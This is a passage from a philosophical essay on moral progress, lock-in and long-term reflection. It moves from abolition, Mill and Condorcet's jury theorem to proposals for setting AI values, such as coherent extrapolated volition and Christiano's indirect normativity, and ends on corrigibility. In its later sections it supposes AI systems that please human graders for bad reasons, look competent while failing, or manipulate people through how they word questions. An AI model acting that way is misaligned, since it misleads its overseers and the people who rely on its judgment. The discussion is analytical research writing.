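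Reducing the risk of extinction can also raise the risk of lock-in. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help prevent attacks with biological weapons but also help those in power stay there. If surveillance cut the annual risk of extinction from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent but raised that of lock-in from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, the total annual risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. With *r* still at 1 per cent, the society's chance of making five corrections in sequence would fall from 13 to 7 per cent.

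Nearly everyone would also need to take part in the reflection. MacAskill estimates that the sun's output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. If early settlers could keep what they claimed, one impatient group could make the most important choice while everyone else was still discussing it. Stopping such groups would require an authority with power over all of human civilisation, and that authority might itself become permanent.

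This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that every step towards safety decides what is valuable. Vaccines and asteroid defences protect people who disagree about nearly everything, and societies can dismantle some safeguards later. A civilisation could also postpone only the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as claiming distant galaxies, and carry on with the rest. It might create a global authority under a treaty that expires after ten years unless it is renewed. But an authority strong enough to stop a spacecraft might also be strong enough to get its treaty renewed repeatedly, for longer each time.

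## Institutions that expose moral error

A treaty that expires every ten years gives people a chance to change its terms or end it, but they will probably renew it each time if nobody tells them what has gone wrong. Schools, courts, newspapers and elections affect whether they find out. These institutions can help a group reach better moral views than its members would have reached separately, but they can also spread the same mistake to everyone if they work badly.

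### Mill on free discussion

In *On Liberty*, Mill gives four main reasons for not silencing an unpopular opinion. The opinion may be true. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is completely true, people who never have to defend it will not understand the grounds for it. In time they may also forget what it means. Mill thought this had happened to Christians who said that the poor are blessed but did not live by that belief.

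Mill's argument that a silenced opinion may be wholly or partly true depends on truth having some advantage in debate. If listeners were as likely to give up a true view for a false one as the reverse, discussion wouldn't make their views more accurate. His points about understanding don't depend on this, since people who have to answer critics will learn the grounds for their own view whoever wins, though they can understand the case for a false view extremely well.

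Mill also holds that we can trust a belief only if everyone is free to try to refute it and nobody has succeeded. Suppose a true view survives a serious challenge nine times in ten and a false one six times in ten. Each challenge a view survives then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5, and surviving ten independent challenges multiplies them by about 58. If false views survive as often as true ones, perhaps because the audience shares the prejudice behind them, then surviving a challenge is no evidence that a view is true.

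Mill thought people needed discussion as well as experience to learn. "There must be discussion," he wrote, "to show how experience is to be interpreted." He also thought they needed to hear objections from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers.

### The errors people inherit

People depend on parents, teachers, clergy, officials and experts for most of what they believe before any debate starts. Allen Buchanan argues in *Political liberalism and social epistemology* (2004) that this dependence is morally dangerous, because trusted people can pass on false beliefs that lead decent people to do terrible things. He uses the name "social moral epistemology" for the study of which institutions best help people acquire the true beliefs they need to act well.

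Buchanan grew up in the segregated American South, where the adults he trusted taught him that black people were naturally inferior. A child in that position may have good moral principles, such as that anyone able to vote responsibly should have the vote. But if her teacher, her minister and the local judge all tell her that black people lack this ability, she will conclude that they should not vote. Thinking harder about her principle would not help, because her error is factual. Her sources also seem to confirm one another, though they may all have learned the error from the same people.

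Buchanan thinks liberal institutions reduce this danger. Free speech and association let people hear views from outside their own circle. Careers open to talent make it more likely that people regarded as experts are actually knowledgeable, and a culture of equality encourages ordinary people to question them. But Britain and the United States had many of these institutions in the 1920s, when eminent biologists in both countries promoted eugenics.

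*Knowing what justice means and being committed to it* asks whether someone misled in this way really has good principles. If the girl understood justice and cared about it, we might expect her to notice the injustice around her. In some cases, the false belief may result from a moral failing. A planter who profits from slavery has a strong motive to believe that his slaves are happy, and better schools might not change his mind.

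### Why argument was not enough

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that power regularly produces this kind of blindness. People who can impose rules on others benefit from believing that the rules are fair, and they can ignore anyone who complains. Much of her evidence comes from the abolition of slavery.

Her lecture on the British case begins with John Newton, a slave trader who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He presumably knew the Golden Rule all along, but he looked back on the trade with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

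Anderson argues that principles like the Golden Rule settled little in the American debate over slavery because both sides accepted them. A slaveholder could agree that he should treat slaves as he would want to be treated in their place, and add that he would then want a master to look after him. Ryrie's *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015) describes some Protestants attacking slavery more and more forcefully while others defended it in increasingly idealistic terms.

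Even slavery's opponents could reason badly about it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson discusses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once because anything less violated their rights. He agreed that slavery violated the slaves' rights too, but proposed freeing them over several decades to avoid ruining their owners. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, wrote in the year the trade ended that slaves were "as yet incapable" of freedom, according to the Acton Institute.

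### What protest and emancipation added

Organised opposition to the slave trade began to grow quickly in Britain in 1787. Jones (1998), in *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838*, calls it the first modern social movement. HistPhil (2023) describes a flood of pamphlets, poems and sermons, and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 alone, Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 names. A backlash against the French Revolution then stalled the campaign. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, and slavery itself continued after that.

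At Christmas 1831, a Baptist deacon named Samuel Sharpe led tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica in a strike. The militia killed hundreds, perhaps many more. Planters also attacked white missionaries, which may have angered the British public more than the killings did. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833.

Anderson groups petitions, boycotts, strikes and escapes together as "contention", by which people show that they reject a rule and make it hard for others to carry on as usual. Contention can supply evidence as well as pressure. American slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and northern workers did not go south in large numbers to become slaves. This is evidence against the slaveholders' claim whichever theory of ethics one accepts.

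Anderson also has a more contentious reason to care about resistance. She is a contractualist who thinks right principles are ones everyone could will together, so mass refusal bears directly on whether a rule is right. But slaveholders refused abolition too, and in America they went to war over it. Anderson needs a reason to give their refusal less weight. She can say that they were judging in their own favour and had the power to ignore everyone else.

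Emancipation then tested the planters' prediction that freed people would not work. Parliament gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and made most former slaves "apprentices". EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that field workers had to work forty and a half hours a week without pay, and that this was due to last until 1840. Antigua's planters chose to skip apprenticeship and freed about 30,000 people on 1 August 1834. *The West Indies in 1837*, by the abolitionists Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey, reports that even slavery's most bigoted supporters there now admitted that free labour was "best and cheapest". Public pressure in Britain helped to end apprenticeship in 1838. In 1862, Child's *The Right Way the Safe Way* still used the West Indies to persuade Americans that emancipation was safe.

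The Antiguan planters may not have learned anything about morality. One had calculated in advance that he would need to pay wages to only a third of the people he would have to support as apprentices. Antigua also had little spare land, so most freed people had to keep working for the estates. In Jamaica, many moved to plots of their own, and sugar production fell by about half. A merchant and a woman growing food for her own family might have disagreed about whether this was a failure or a success.

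If experience has to be interpreted, as Mill says, then it matters who interprets it. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people, by contesting the terms on which they worked, changed what others understood freedom to mean. They ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them if they had designed the new system from their own moral principles.

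A single case can't establish a general law. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath, and 80,000 Hours reports that he considers moral progress far from inevitable. Protest and argument are also hard to separate, since petitions contain arguments and most signers owned no slaves. The evidence best supports the conclusion that argument can persuade bystanders, but people who profit from a wrong usually need pressure or new experience as well.

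Even this affects who must be able to speak. If Condorcet had discussed his timetable with slaves, they could have told him what those decades would be like. Pearlman and Williams argue that we have a duty to defer to marginalised people about harms they have suffered, but that other reasons can outweigh it. Their argument is most convincing about what a harm was like. It gives less guidance about remedies, on which people who have suffered the same harm often disagree.

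### Those who cannot protest

Chickens cannot petition for better treatment, and Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that future people cannot defend their interests in politics or markets. If moral progress always required the victims to organise, the treatment of these groups could not improve.

The British antislavery campaign gives some reason for optimism. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) studies it for lessons about ending animal farming. Animal Charity Evaluators notes that animal advocates, like the British abolitionists, have to persuade people with little or no personal connection to the victims. But the abolitionists could also rely on enslaved people's own testimony.

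Animals can give simpler evidence. T. C. Danbury and colleagues found in 2000 that lame chickens ate more food containing a painkiller than healthy ones did, which suggests that lameness hurts. Like a slave's escape, the choice shows something about the animal's condition that its owner might prefer to deny. But a chicken cannot object if researchers misinterpret its behaviour or farmers measure only its weight.

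Future people cannot give evidence or complain when a society misjudges their interests. Wales has a commissioner to speak for them, and other governments have tried similar offices, but if a commissioner misunderstands those interests, other living people have to notice the mistake. A society could therefore become very good at exposing wrongs among its living members and still be badly mistaken about what it owes to animals and to people not yet born.

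### When to trust a majority

In 1785, Condorcet published a mathematical argument that a group can be wiser than its members. Suppose *n* people, where *n* is odd, vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each has a probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

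Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. As the group grows, the total rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

The table shows how fast this happens. In its last column, people are right 60 per cent of the time on most questions, but a shared prejudice reduces this to 35 per cent on one question in five. Each person is still right 55 per cent of the time overall.

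| Voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Right 55% of the time, with shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 78% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

When voters share a prejudice, the majority is right at most about 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote, because adding voters helps correct individual mistakes but not mistakes that most of them share.

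Moral judgments fit the theorem's conditions badly. People who went to the same schools and churches don't judge independently, so Buchanan's girl would learn little by polling her classmates. The theorem also requires competent voters. A vote among Jamaican planters on whether slaves were content would probably have been less reliable than a coin toss, and adding more planters would have made it worse. Voters also can't tell from the result whether they are competent or prejudiced, since either kind of group would produce a large majority.

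The theorem also assumes that the same answer is correct for everyone. A realist can accept this, but an idealising subjectivist may think that different voters have different correct values. If so, voters can't learn their own correct values from a majority vote, though it might still help them with questions of fact, such as whether a policy would reduce suffering.

The theorem supports letting more kinds of people vote where its conditions roughly hold. Former slaves, for example, would have made mistakes too, but probably different ones from the planters.

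### When people agree too soon

People usually talk to each other before a vote. This spreads good arguments, but it can also spread evidence that is misleading by chance. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a network model like the one Weatherall and colleagues later used to study tobacco propaganda.

In the earlier example, ten scientists each test a slightly better treatment on ten patients. Suppose each starts out 60 per cent confident that the treatment is better, and gives it up if this confidence falls below 50 per cent. If everyone sees all hundred results, there is about a one in ten chance that bad luck will make them all give it up at once, and nobody would then collect the results that could show they were wrong.

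Now suppose the scientists sit in a circle and each hears only from their two neighbours. With less evidence, each has a slightly higher chance of giving up, about 14 per cent. But the chance that all ten give up after this round is well under one in a hundred, and those who carry on may later persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the truth.

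Zollman later suggested that this may have happened in research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for them until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause many ulcers. Zollman also found that scientists with strong initial opinions can protect a group from agreeing too soon, because they keep testing unpopular ideas. But when stubborn scientists also communicated poorly, the group could take far too long to agree.

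Later work limits the result. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that restricting communication helps only when a problem is hard, for instance with few researchers, small samples or only a slight difference between the options. On easier problems, groups that share everything learn faster and do just as well. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of the model's assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on context.

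Moral questions seem to be at the hard end of this range, which gives some reason to protect communities that live and think differently. But diversity can harm the people who live with it. If a society allows a cruel practice to continue so that everyone can learn from the results, the evidence comes from the victims' suffering.

### What happens when people deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what a public would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. Organisers question a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss balanced briefing materials, and then question them again.

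In September 2019, *America in One Room* brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Trained moderators led small groups, which prepared questions for experts and politicians with opposing views. Participants did not have to agree. More than 800 other voters answered the same questions without attending, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news.

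Many opinions changed substantially. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for some expensive proposals, such as a government bond for every newborn child, also fell. Supporters of each party felt more warmly toward the other. A year later, the participants' voting still differed from the control group's.

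These results show that people with strong party loyalties can change their minds when they talk under good conditions, but not that their new opinions are better. The two parties moved closer together on many issues, though the truth need not lie between their original positions. If Americans had held a similar event about slavery in 1850, the participants might well have compromised on something like Condorcet's slow emancipation.

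Undocumented immigrants can't register to vote, so the sample that discussed their future presumably included none of them. The case for calling the change an improvement would be stronger if a sample that included them had moved the same way, if we knew that participants had given up factual errors, and if other organisers with different briefing materials got similar results. Even then, we wouldn't know whether people had changed their basic values or only learned more about how immigration works.

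### What should stay the same

Anyone who wants reflection to continue for centuries will want stable institutions, but a society can be stable because it ignores criticism. The US Constitution originally banned, until 1808, any amendment that would let Congress prohibit the import of slaves. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives automatically set aside petitions against slavery. These measures protected the acceptance of slavery from the people most likely to show what was wrong with it.

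Moral reflection benefits most from stability in the rules for changing one's mind. These include protection for dissenters, regular elections, accurate public records and some way to repeal any law. Such rules let people keep disagreeing about what is valuable and act on their current views without making them permanent. Barrett and Schmidt describe institutions that aim to become "better at getting better" through experiment and learning, and such institutions need this kind of stability.

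The rules can be mistaken too. A right to petition might apply only to men, for example, so people need to be able to change the rules as well as the laws. But some changes are much harder to undo than others. A country that lowers its voting age can raise it again after the next election. If it abolishes elections, people who later regret it may have no peaceful way to restore them. A reasonable test of a change is whether those who lose from it can still object, and whether everyone else can still act on those objections.

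A society can keep its conclusions open to challenge without treating slavery as an undecided question. It can ban slavery, make the ban very hard to repeal and still let people argue about it. Former slaveholders can still complain under a ban, but slavery would silence the people who know most about what is wrong with it.

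## Reasoning environments built on purpose

Some writers on artificial intelligence want to build a good environment for a reasoner from scratch and then act on its conclusions, whereas a society has to repair its institutions while people live under them. These writers expect someone to build a very powerful AI and have to give it goals before anyone knows which goals are right. The general name for their approach is indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

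### Three designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition. He proposes that an AI predict the volition of all humanity, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

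The AI would also need more agreement to do something than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should then stop people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but should not fill everyone's life with them.

Nobody can bribe or threaten the reasoners in this design, because they exist only as predictions. The design should also protect humanity from the programmers' moral opinions, since the programmers choose only a starting procedure, which the predicted people can replace. But Yudkowsky assumes that an AI could predict how billions of people would argue and grow, and that their wishes would overlap enough to be useful. He admits that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each endorsed by the predicted people who reach it. LessWrong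 Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values may not converge among the proposal's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made do with one person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains, his design combines a mathematical model of a single human brain with a description of surroundings in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version of the resulting definition, where *w* is a possible world:

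*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI tries to make *U* as large as possible. To do this, it only has to reason about what the person would probably conclude. It doesn't have to run the simulation, just as we can define the number of primes with fewer than a trillion digits without being able to count them.

This design mainly protects the thinker from time pressure. People who fear a catastrophe next year can leave the philosophy to someone who has centuries to work on it. But the design assumes that this person would stay sane and well-meaning, and that the details of the surroundings would not determine the answer. Christiano claimed only to have specified a goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", and said it was not an adequate solution.

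Wei Dai worries that sudden power or unfamiliar situations could corrupt human values. He suggests emulating people (running detailed computer copies of their brains) in a familiar and supportive virtual setting with companions. This would shield them from strange circumstances and from powerful agents who want to manipulate them. An AI would ultimately aim at whatever these people would endorse in reflective equilibrium.

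Dai expects the full simulation to need too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people to estimate what the emulated people would say. If the actual people became corrupted, the AI could later stop relying on them and work out the emulated people's conclusions itself. The plan assumes that the AI keeps its original aim until then, and that comfortable people in familiar places are good judges of an unfamiliar world.

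### A village sealed for a million years

Suppose a hundred emulated people enter a pleasant virtual village and debate ethics for a million years of their own time, with no outside contact. If they run a million times faster than ordinary brains, this takes one calendar year. An AI then adopts their conclusions. The village is closest to Dai's design, but most of its difficulties also affect the other two designs.

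In a group this small, a view can spread to everyone or die out by chance. Suppose the villagers start evenly split between two theories, and once a year each of them adopts the view of a villager picked at random. They will all agree after about 140 years on average, and either theory is equally likely to win. If villagers are 1 per cent more likely to copy someone who holds the true theory, the chance that they eventually agree on the truth is about 73 per cent. In a village of a thousand, that chance is above 99.9 per cent.

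People can rediscover a theory that has died out, but a lone dissenter has to win over 99 neighbours. If dissenters revive both theories at the same low rate, all hundred villagers will accept the true theory about 88 per cent of the time in the long run. Waiting longer will not raise that figure. Real people also weigh arguments, which might give the truth a much larger advantage than 1 per cent.

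The designers could at least detect this kind of drift by running the village again. If ten runs from the same start end with very different conclusions, the result depended on accidents. Yudkowsky calls such unpredictability "spread", and he wants the AI to leave a question open when spread is high.

Rerunning the village would not expose a mistake that every villager shared on arrival. If one person in a hundred holds a true but unpopular view, a random group of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of including someone who holds it, and a random group of ten has less than a 10 per cent chance. A hundred prosperous Englishmen who entered in 1750 would have included no enslaved person and would have had no way to bring one in later.

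Yudkowsky avoids sampling by including everyone alive, but this also includes any prejudice that nearly everyone shares. He asks people who think humanity is rotten what they are comparing it with. They must be imagining something better, and a human mind produced that image, so the AI can find the standard in the same minds as the faults. This is a good reply for people who are ashamed of their cruelty, but it doesn't help with Caligula, who has no such standard for the AI to find.

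Isolating the village from manipulators also isolates it from critics and new problems. Dai imagines someone who discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to have feelings, and who must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, or to do so after saving a copy they don't plan to run. Dai doubts that we can trust instincts formed in ordinary life to answer such questions, but people in a familiar village might never face them. Christiano has replied to a similar worry that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views. That helps only people who suspect they are missing something, and few of the Englishmen of 1750 would have thought to ask to experience slavery.

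Copies of the villagers made before they entered could provide some outside criticism. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a civilisation able to emulate brains could preserve whole minds and ask them about later choices. Yudkowsky considers a similar safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by marriages between black and white people. The judge's disgust would show how much the villagers had changed, but not whether they had improved. A judge who could question them at length might learn their reasons, but might also be talked into their mistakes.

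Whoever designs the village has great power over what the villagers conclude. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but having been hungry may be part of why people care about others' suffering. The designer has to decide whether the villagers will ever go hungry and how long they will have to think. Either choice could change what they end up valuing, though both look like technical details.

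A designer could also cheat by undoing unwanted outcomes. Cold Takes gives the example of a virtual village programmed to return to an earlier state whenever a religion other than the designer's becomes dominant. If free debate would lead the villagers to the designer's religion only one time in twenty, the designer will need twenty attempts on average. The villagers will remember only the last attempt, so they will sincerely report that nobody pressured them.

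Yudkowsky offers designers a thought experiment for examining their own motives. In it, terrorists are about to build the AI, and they honestly want to avoid a terrible mistake. They would refuse to adopt the designers' values. The best advice they might accept is to distrust their present opinions, work out what they would think if they knew more, and include everyone else's views too. The designers should then follow that advice themselves. This is a strong argument against building one's own values into the AI, but it leaves open who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees, so chickens would again depend on the goodwill of people who eat them.

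### Reasoners that people train

Emulating a human brain may be decades away, if it is possible at all, but AI systems that discuss ethics already exist. Training does for them roughly what upbringing and society do for a person. The trainers choose much of the text a system learns from, grade its answers, and adjust it to give more answers like those they graded highly. This gives them more control than a propagandist or a teacher has over a pupil, and they could use it to indoctrinate the system or to teach it well.

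Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) argues that how AI systems reason about philosophy could matter a great deal. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself. Philosophers often ask how a familiar concept applies to a case that nobody had in mind when they learned it, and AIs in a fast-changing world will have to do this constantly. One of his examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend our moral practices to pigs, but we could still care that an AI extends them in a way we would endorse. He therefore wants AIs to do philosophy in a "human-like" way, which need not be the objectively correct way.

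An AI would need both the ability and the disposition to do this kind of philosophy. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, so he worries more about the disposition. A system might know exactly how people would apply the idea of honesty to a new case and still apply it differently.

Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on this. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone. Manipulation is one of his main exceptions. Suppose an AI can foresee that a woman will approve or reject its plan depending on how it words a question. It can't simply ask her which wording would be manipulative, because it would have to choose how to word that question too. Researchers will probably rely on capable AIs while they study this problem, so they need to worry about being manipulated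 before they have solved it.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more ambitious in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. He wants AIs that find the right answers. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could, in principle, create AIs that do this for the moral questions that matter. Even if AIs fell short, he thinks they would probably come closer than people do.

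His main argument is that people already know many things they can't directly verify. He knows, for example, that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, and the ability to do philosophy came as a by-product. If a process that didn't select for philosophical ability could produce as much of it as we have, he argues, people who deliberately train AIs to be good at philosophy should be able to produce more.

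The leprechaun example gives Bentham's Bulldog's argument less support than it needs. We reject the leprechaun using habits of reasoning that have worked on many questions we could check. Knowing that pain is bad may require a starting intuition that those habits don't supply, and he concedes that reflection might only make an AI's mistakes more consistent. He also considers the objection that a system that can't feel pain might not be able to see why it is bad. He replies that AIs will learn human judgments from their training text, and that people could build conscious AIs if necessary. A system that learned our judgment about pain this way may well be right, but its agreement with us isn't independent evidence that we are right.

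Bentham's Bulldog has the impression that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, though he reports no test of this. To test whether models can state a view precisely and anticipate objections, professional philosophers could mark essays without knowing which ones a model had written. Their marks would be weaker evidence about whether the models' conclusions were true, since the markers disagree with one another about that. They might also give good marks to essays that are persuasive but inaccurate. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI most persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

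### Who grades the graders?

Bentham's Bulldog proposes training AIs in stages to be better philosophers. People can often recognise better philosophy than they could write, so human philosophers could grade AIs until some of the AIs surpassed them. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. In an interview with him for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

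One reason for doubt is that graders can pass on their blind spots. A philosopher who has never noticed that an argument ignores animals won't mark it down for that, and the AIs that do well may learn to ignore animals too. If each generation had a 97 per cent chance of passing on sound judgment, and nobody could restore it once it was lost, it would have about a 54 per cent chance of surviving twenty generations. But a later generation might notice the omission and correct it, as human students sometimes do.

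Dai's reply to Carlsmith is more pessimistic. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and there is no final authority to check it against. A highly capable system trained to please human graders might find answers that please them for bad reasons. It might also look competent while failing to do something important that human philosophers do. Dai fears that AIs could overtake people in most fields while their philosophy remained poor or distorted, and that by then it would be too late to stop. The AIs might recognise their own weakness as a reason to pause, but he doubts they would by default.

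Dai traces much of the difficulty to the lack of a good explicit account of what philosophy is or should be. His interview with Forethought discussed whether people must solve this problem, called metaphilosophy, before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the future. That requirement may be too strict, since mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone gave a fully precise account of proof. But mathematicians usually agreed about which proofs worked, while philosophers often disagree about which arguments do.

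Dai infers from philosophers' disagreements that much of human philosophy must be wrong. This makes "human-like" a difficult target, because trainers would have to choose whose philosophy to copy. They could impose their own tradition on everyone else, try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or try to find a compromise between them. Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different ways of reflecting, and leaves open whose way an AI should follow.

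### Rejecting strange conclusions

Trainers can also do to an AI what the dishonest designer does to the village, without meaning any harm. If a system reaches a moral conclusion that seems absurd, they may assume something went wrong and retrain it. Bentham's Bulldog and Moorhouse discussed how selecting against "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

Suppose trainers produce a hundred systems. Sixty reach a true conclusion that the trainers find bizarre, 25 agree with the trainers' mistaken view, and 15 conclude something bizarre and false. If the trainers discard every bizarre result, they will keep only the 25 systems that share their mistake. If those 25 then grade the next generation, the mistake may become very hard to remove. The same policy would have discarded only errors if the trainers' view had been true and the bizarre ones false, and the trainers can't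 tell from the results which situation they are in.

Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to assess the quality of an AI's reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusion. This would keep them from penalizing some conclusions that seem strange but are true. He allows an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must be faulty, such as that the Earth is flat. The exception is reasonable for the shape of the Earth, which we can check, but in ethics, a grader in 1750 might have used it to reject an argument that women are equal to men.

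Keeping every strange conclusion would be no safer, since a system that recommends torture is probably faulty. Trainers could instead refuse to act on such a conclusion but preserve the system and its arguments for others to examine. This would take few resources compared with training the system. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give a more general reason not to treat human approval as the final test. They doubt that AIs should follow human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

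### What agreement between systems would show

A proposal by Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog considers perhaps the most promising, relies less on human taste. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to the systems that did best. A method that succeeds at forecasting might still fail in ethics, especially if success in ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions.

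Bentham's Bulldog adds that if AIs trained in very different ways gave similar answers, that would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they could all have made the same mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each system is right 70 per cent of the time. The last column of the table also includes a 20 per cent chance that something the systems share, such as the human writing they learned from, makes them all give the same answer whether or not it is true.

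| Systems, all giving the same answer | Odds that they are right, if independent | Odds with a possible shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 13 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10 | about 4,800 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | about 23 million to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

When systems may share a bias, unanimous agreement among twenty of them is weaker evidence that they are right than unanimous agreement among three. Twenty independent systems that are each right 70 per cent of the time would almost never all agree, so when they do, a shared bias is nearly always the reason. More accurate systems would agree more often without any bias, so their agreement would be stronger evidence.

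Developers could therefore learn more by varying the systems' training than by adding more systems. They might use different graders, or leave modern moral philosophy out of one system's training and see whether it reaches similar ideas anyway. They could also give some systems a known prejudice and check whether reflection removes it. If the prejudice survived, the systems' agreement on other questions would deserve less trust. Carlsmith recommends a similar experiment, in which AIs reflect, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see what happens.

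Even independent systems might agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth, for instance because a certain view helps any agent get what it wants. And if Carlsmith is right that some philosophy depends on contingent facts about people, twenty systems could all extend the concept of honesty in a way that few humans would accept after reflection. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two systems reason equally well about everything we can check and still differ over whether pigs may be used in experiments, at least one of them is wrong or the answer depends on where a reasoner starts. In either case, we should not let either one settle the question permanently.

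## Can a flawed environment correct itself?

Leaving a moral question open is useful only if people will later be in a better position to answer it. Nobody has ever reflected in surroundings free of danger, deceit and ignorance, so any improvement has to start from flawed surroundings. Suppose a country has a timid press and corrupt courts. A few reporters expose a judge who takes bribes, and an honest judge replaces him. When a minister tries to silence the reporters, the new judge rules in their favour, and they go on to investigate the minister.

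The hope that moral reflection could improve in the same way rests on an argument like this:

1. Reasoners in a moderately good environment notice some of its faults.
2. They want to repair some of the faults they notice, and are able to.
3. Each repair makes them better at noticing and repairing the faults that remain.
4. New faults do not appear faster than they repair old ones.
5. No serious fault stays hidden from people who have repaired the others.
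6. Therefore their environment will become nearly as benign as it could be, and they will reason about values nearly as well as a benign environment allows.

The argument depends most on the third premise, but the process it describes can also run in reverse. If the minister silences the reporters before they expose the judge, corrupt judges have less to fear, and the next minister will find the press even easier to silence. The second premise can fail even where everyone sees what is wrong, because the people who benefit from a fault are often the ones with the power to fix it. The fifth premise is also doubtful. A society with excellent courts and newspapers might still confine chickens in cages, since chickens can't use either to protect themselves.

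### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is like a valley where rain that falls anywhere runs down to the same lake. If correct values lie at the bottom of a broad valley, people with many different faults could all reach them, but if the valley is narrow, a small fault at the start could lead them somewhere else.

Christiano used the idea in *Corrigibility* (2017) to argue that people who build AI don't have to get its values exactly right. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its owners find and correct the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An AI with a distorted copy of its owner's values would normally pass the distortion on to any AI it built. A corrigible AI would want its successors to share the owner's actual values, including the parts it had not yet understood. Even if it had only a rough idea of what its owner wants, it could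 tell that she would want it to understand her better. Christiano compares such systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who are much safer than walkers on a balance beam. He admits that this is a simplification, and that some apparently small errors would still be disastrous.

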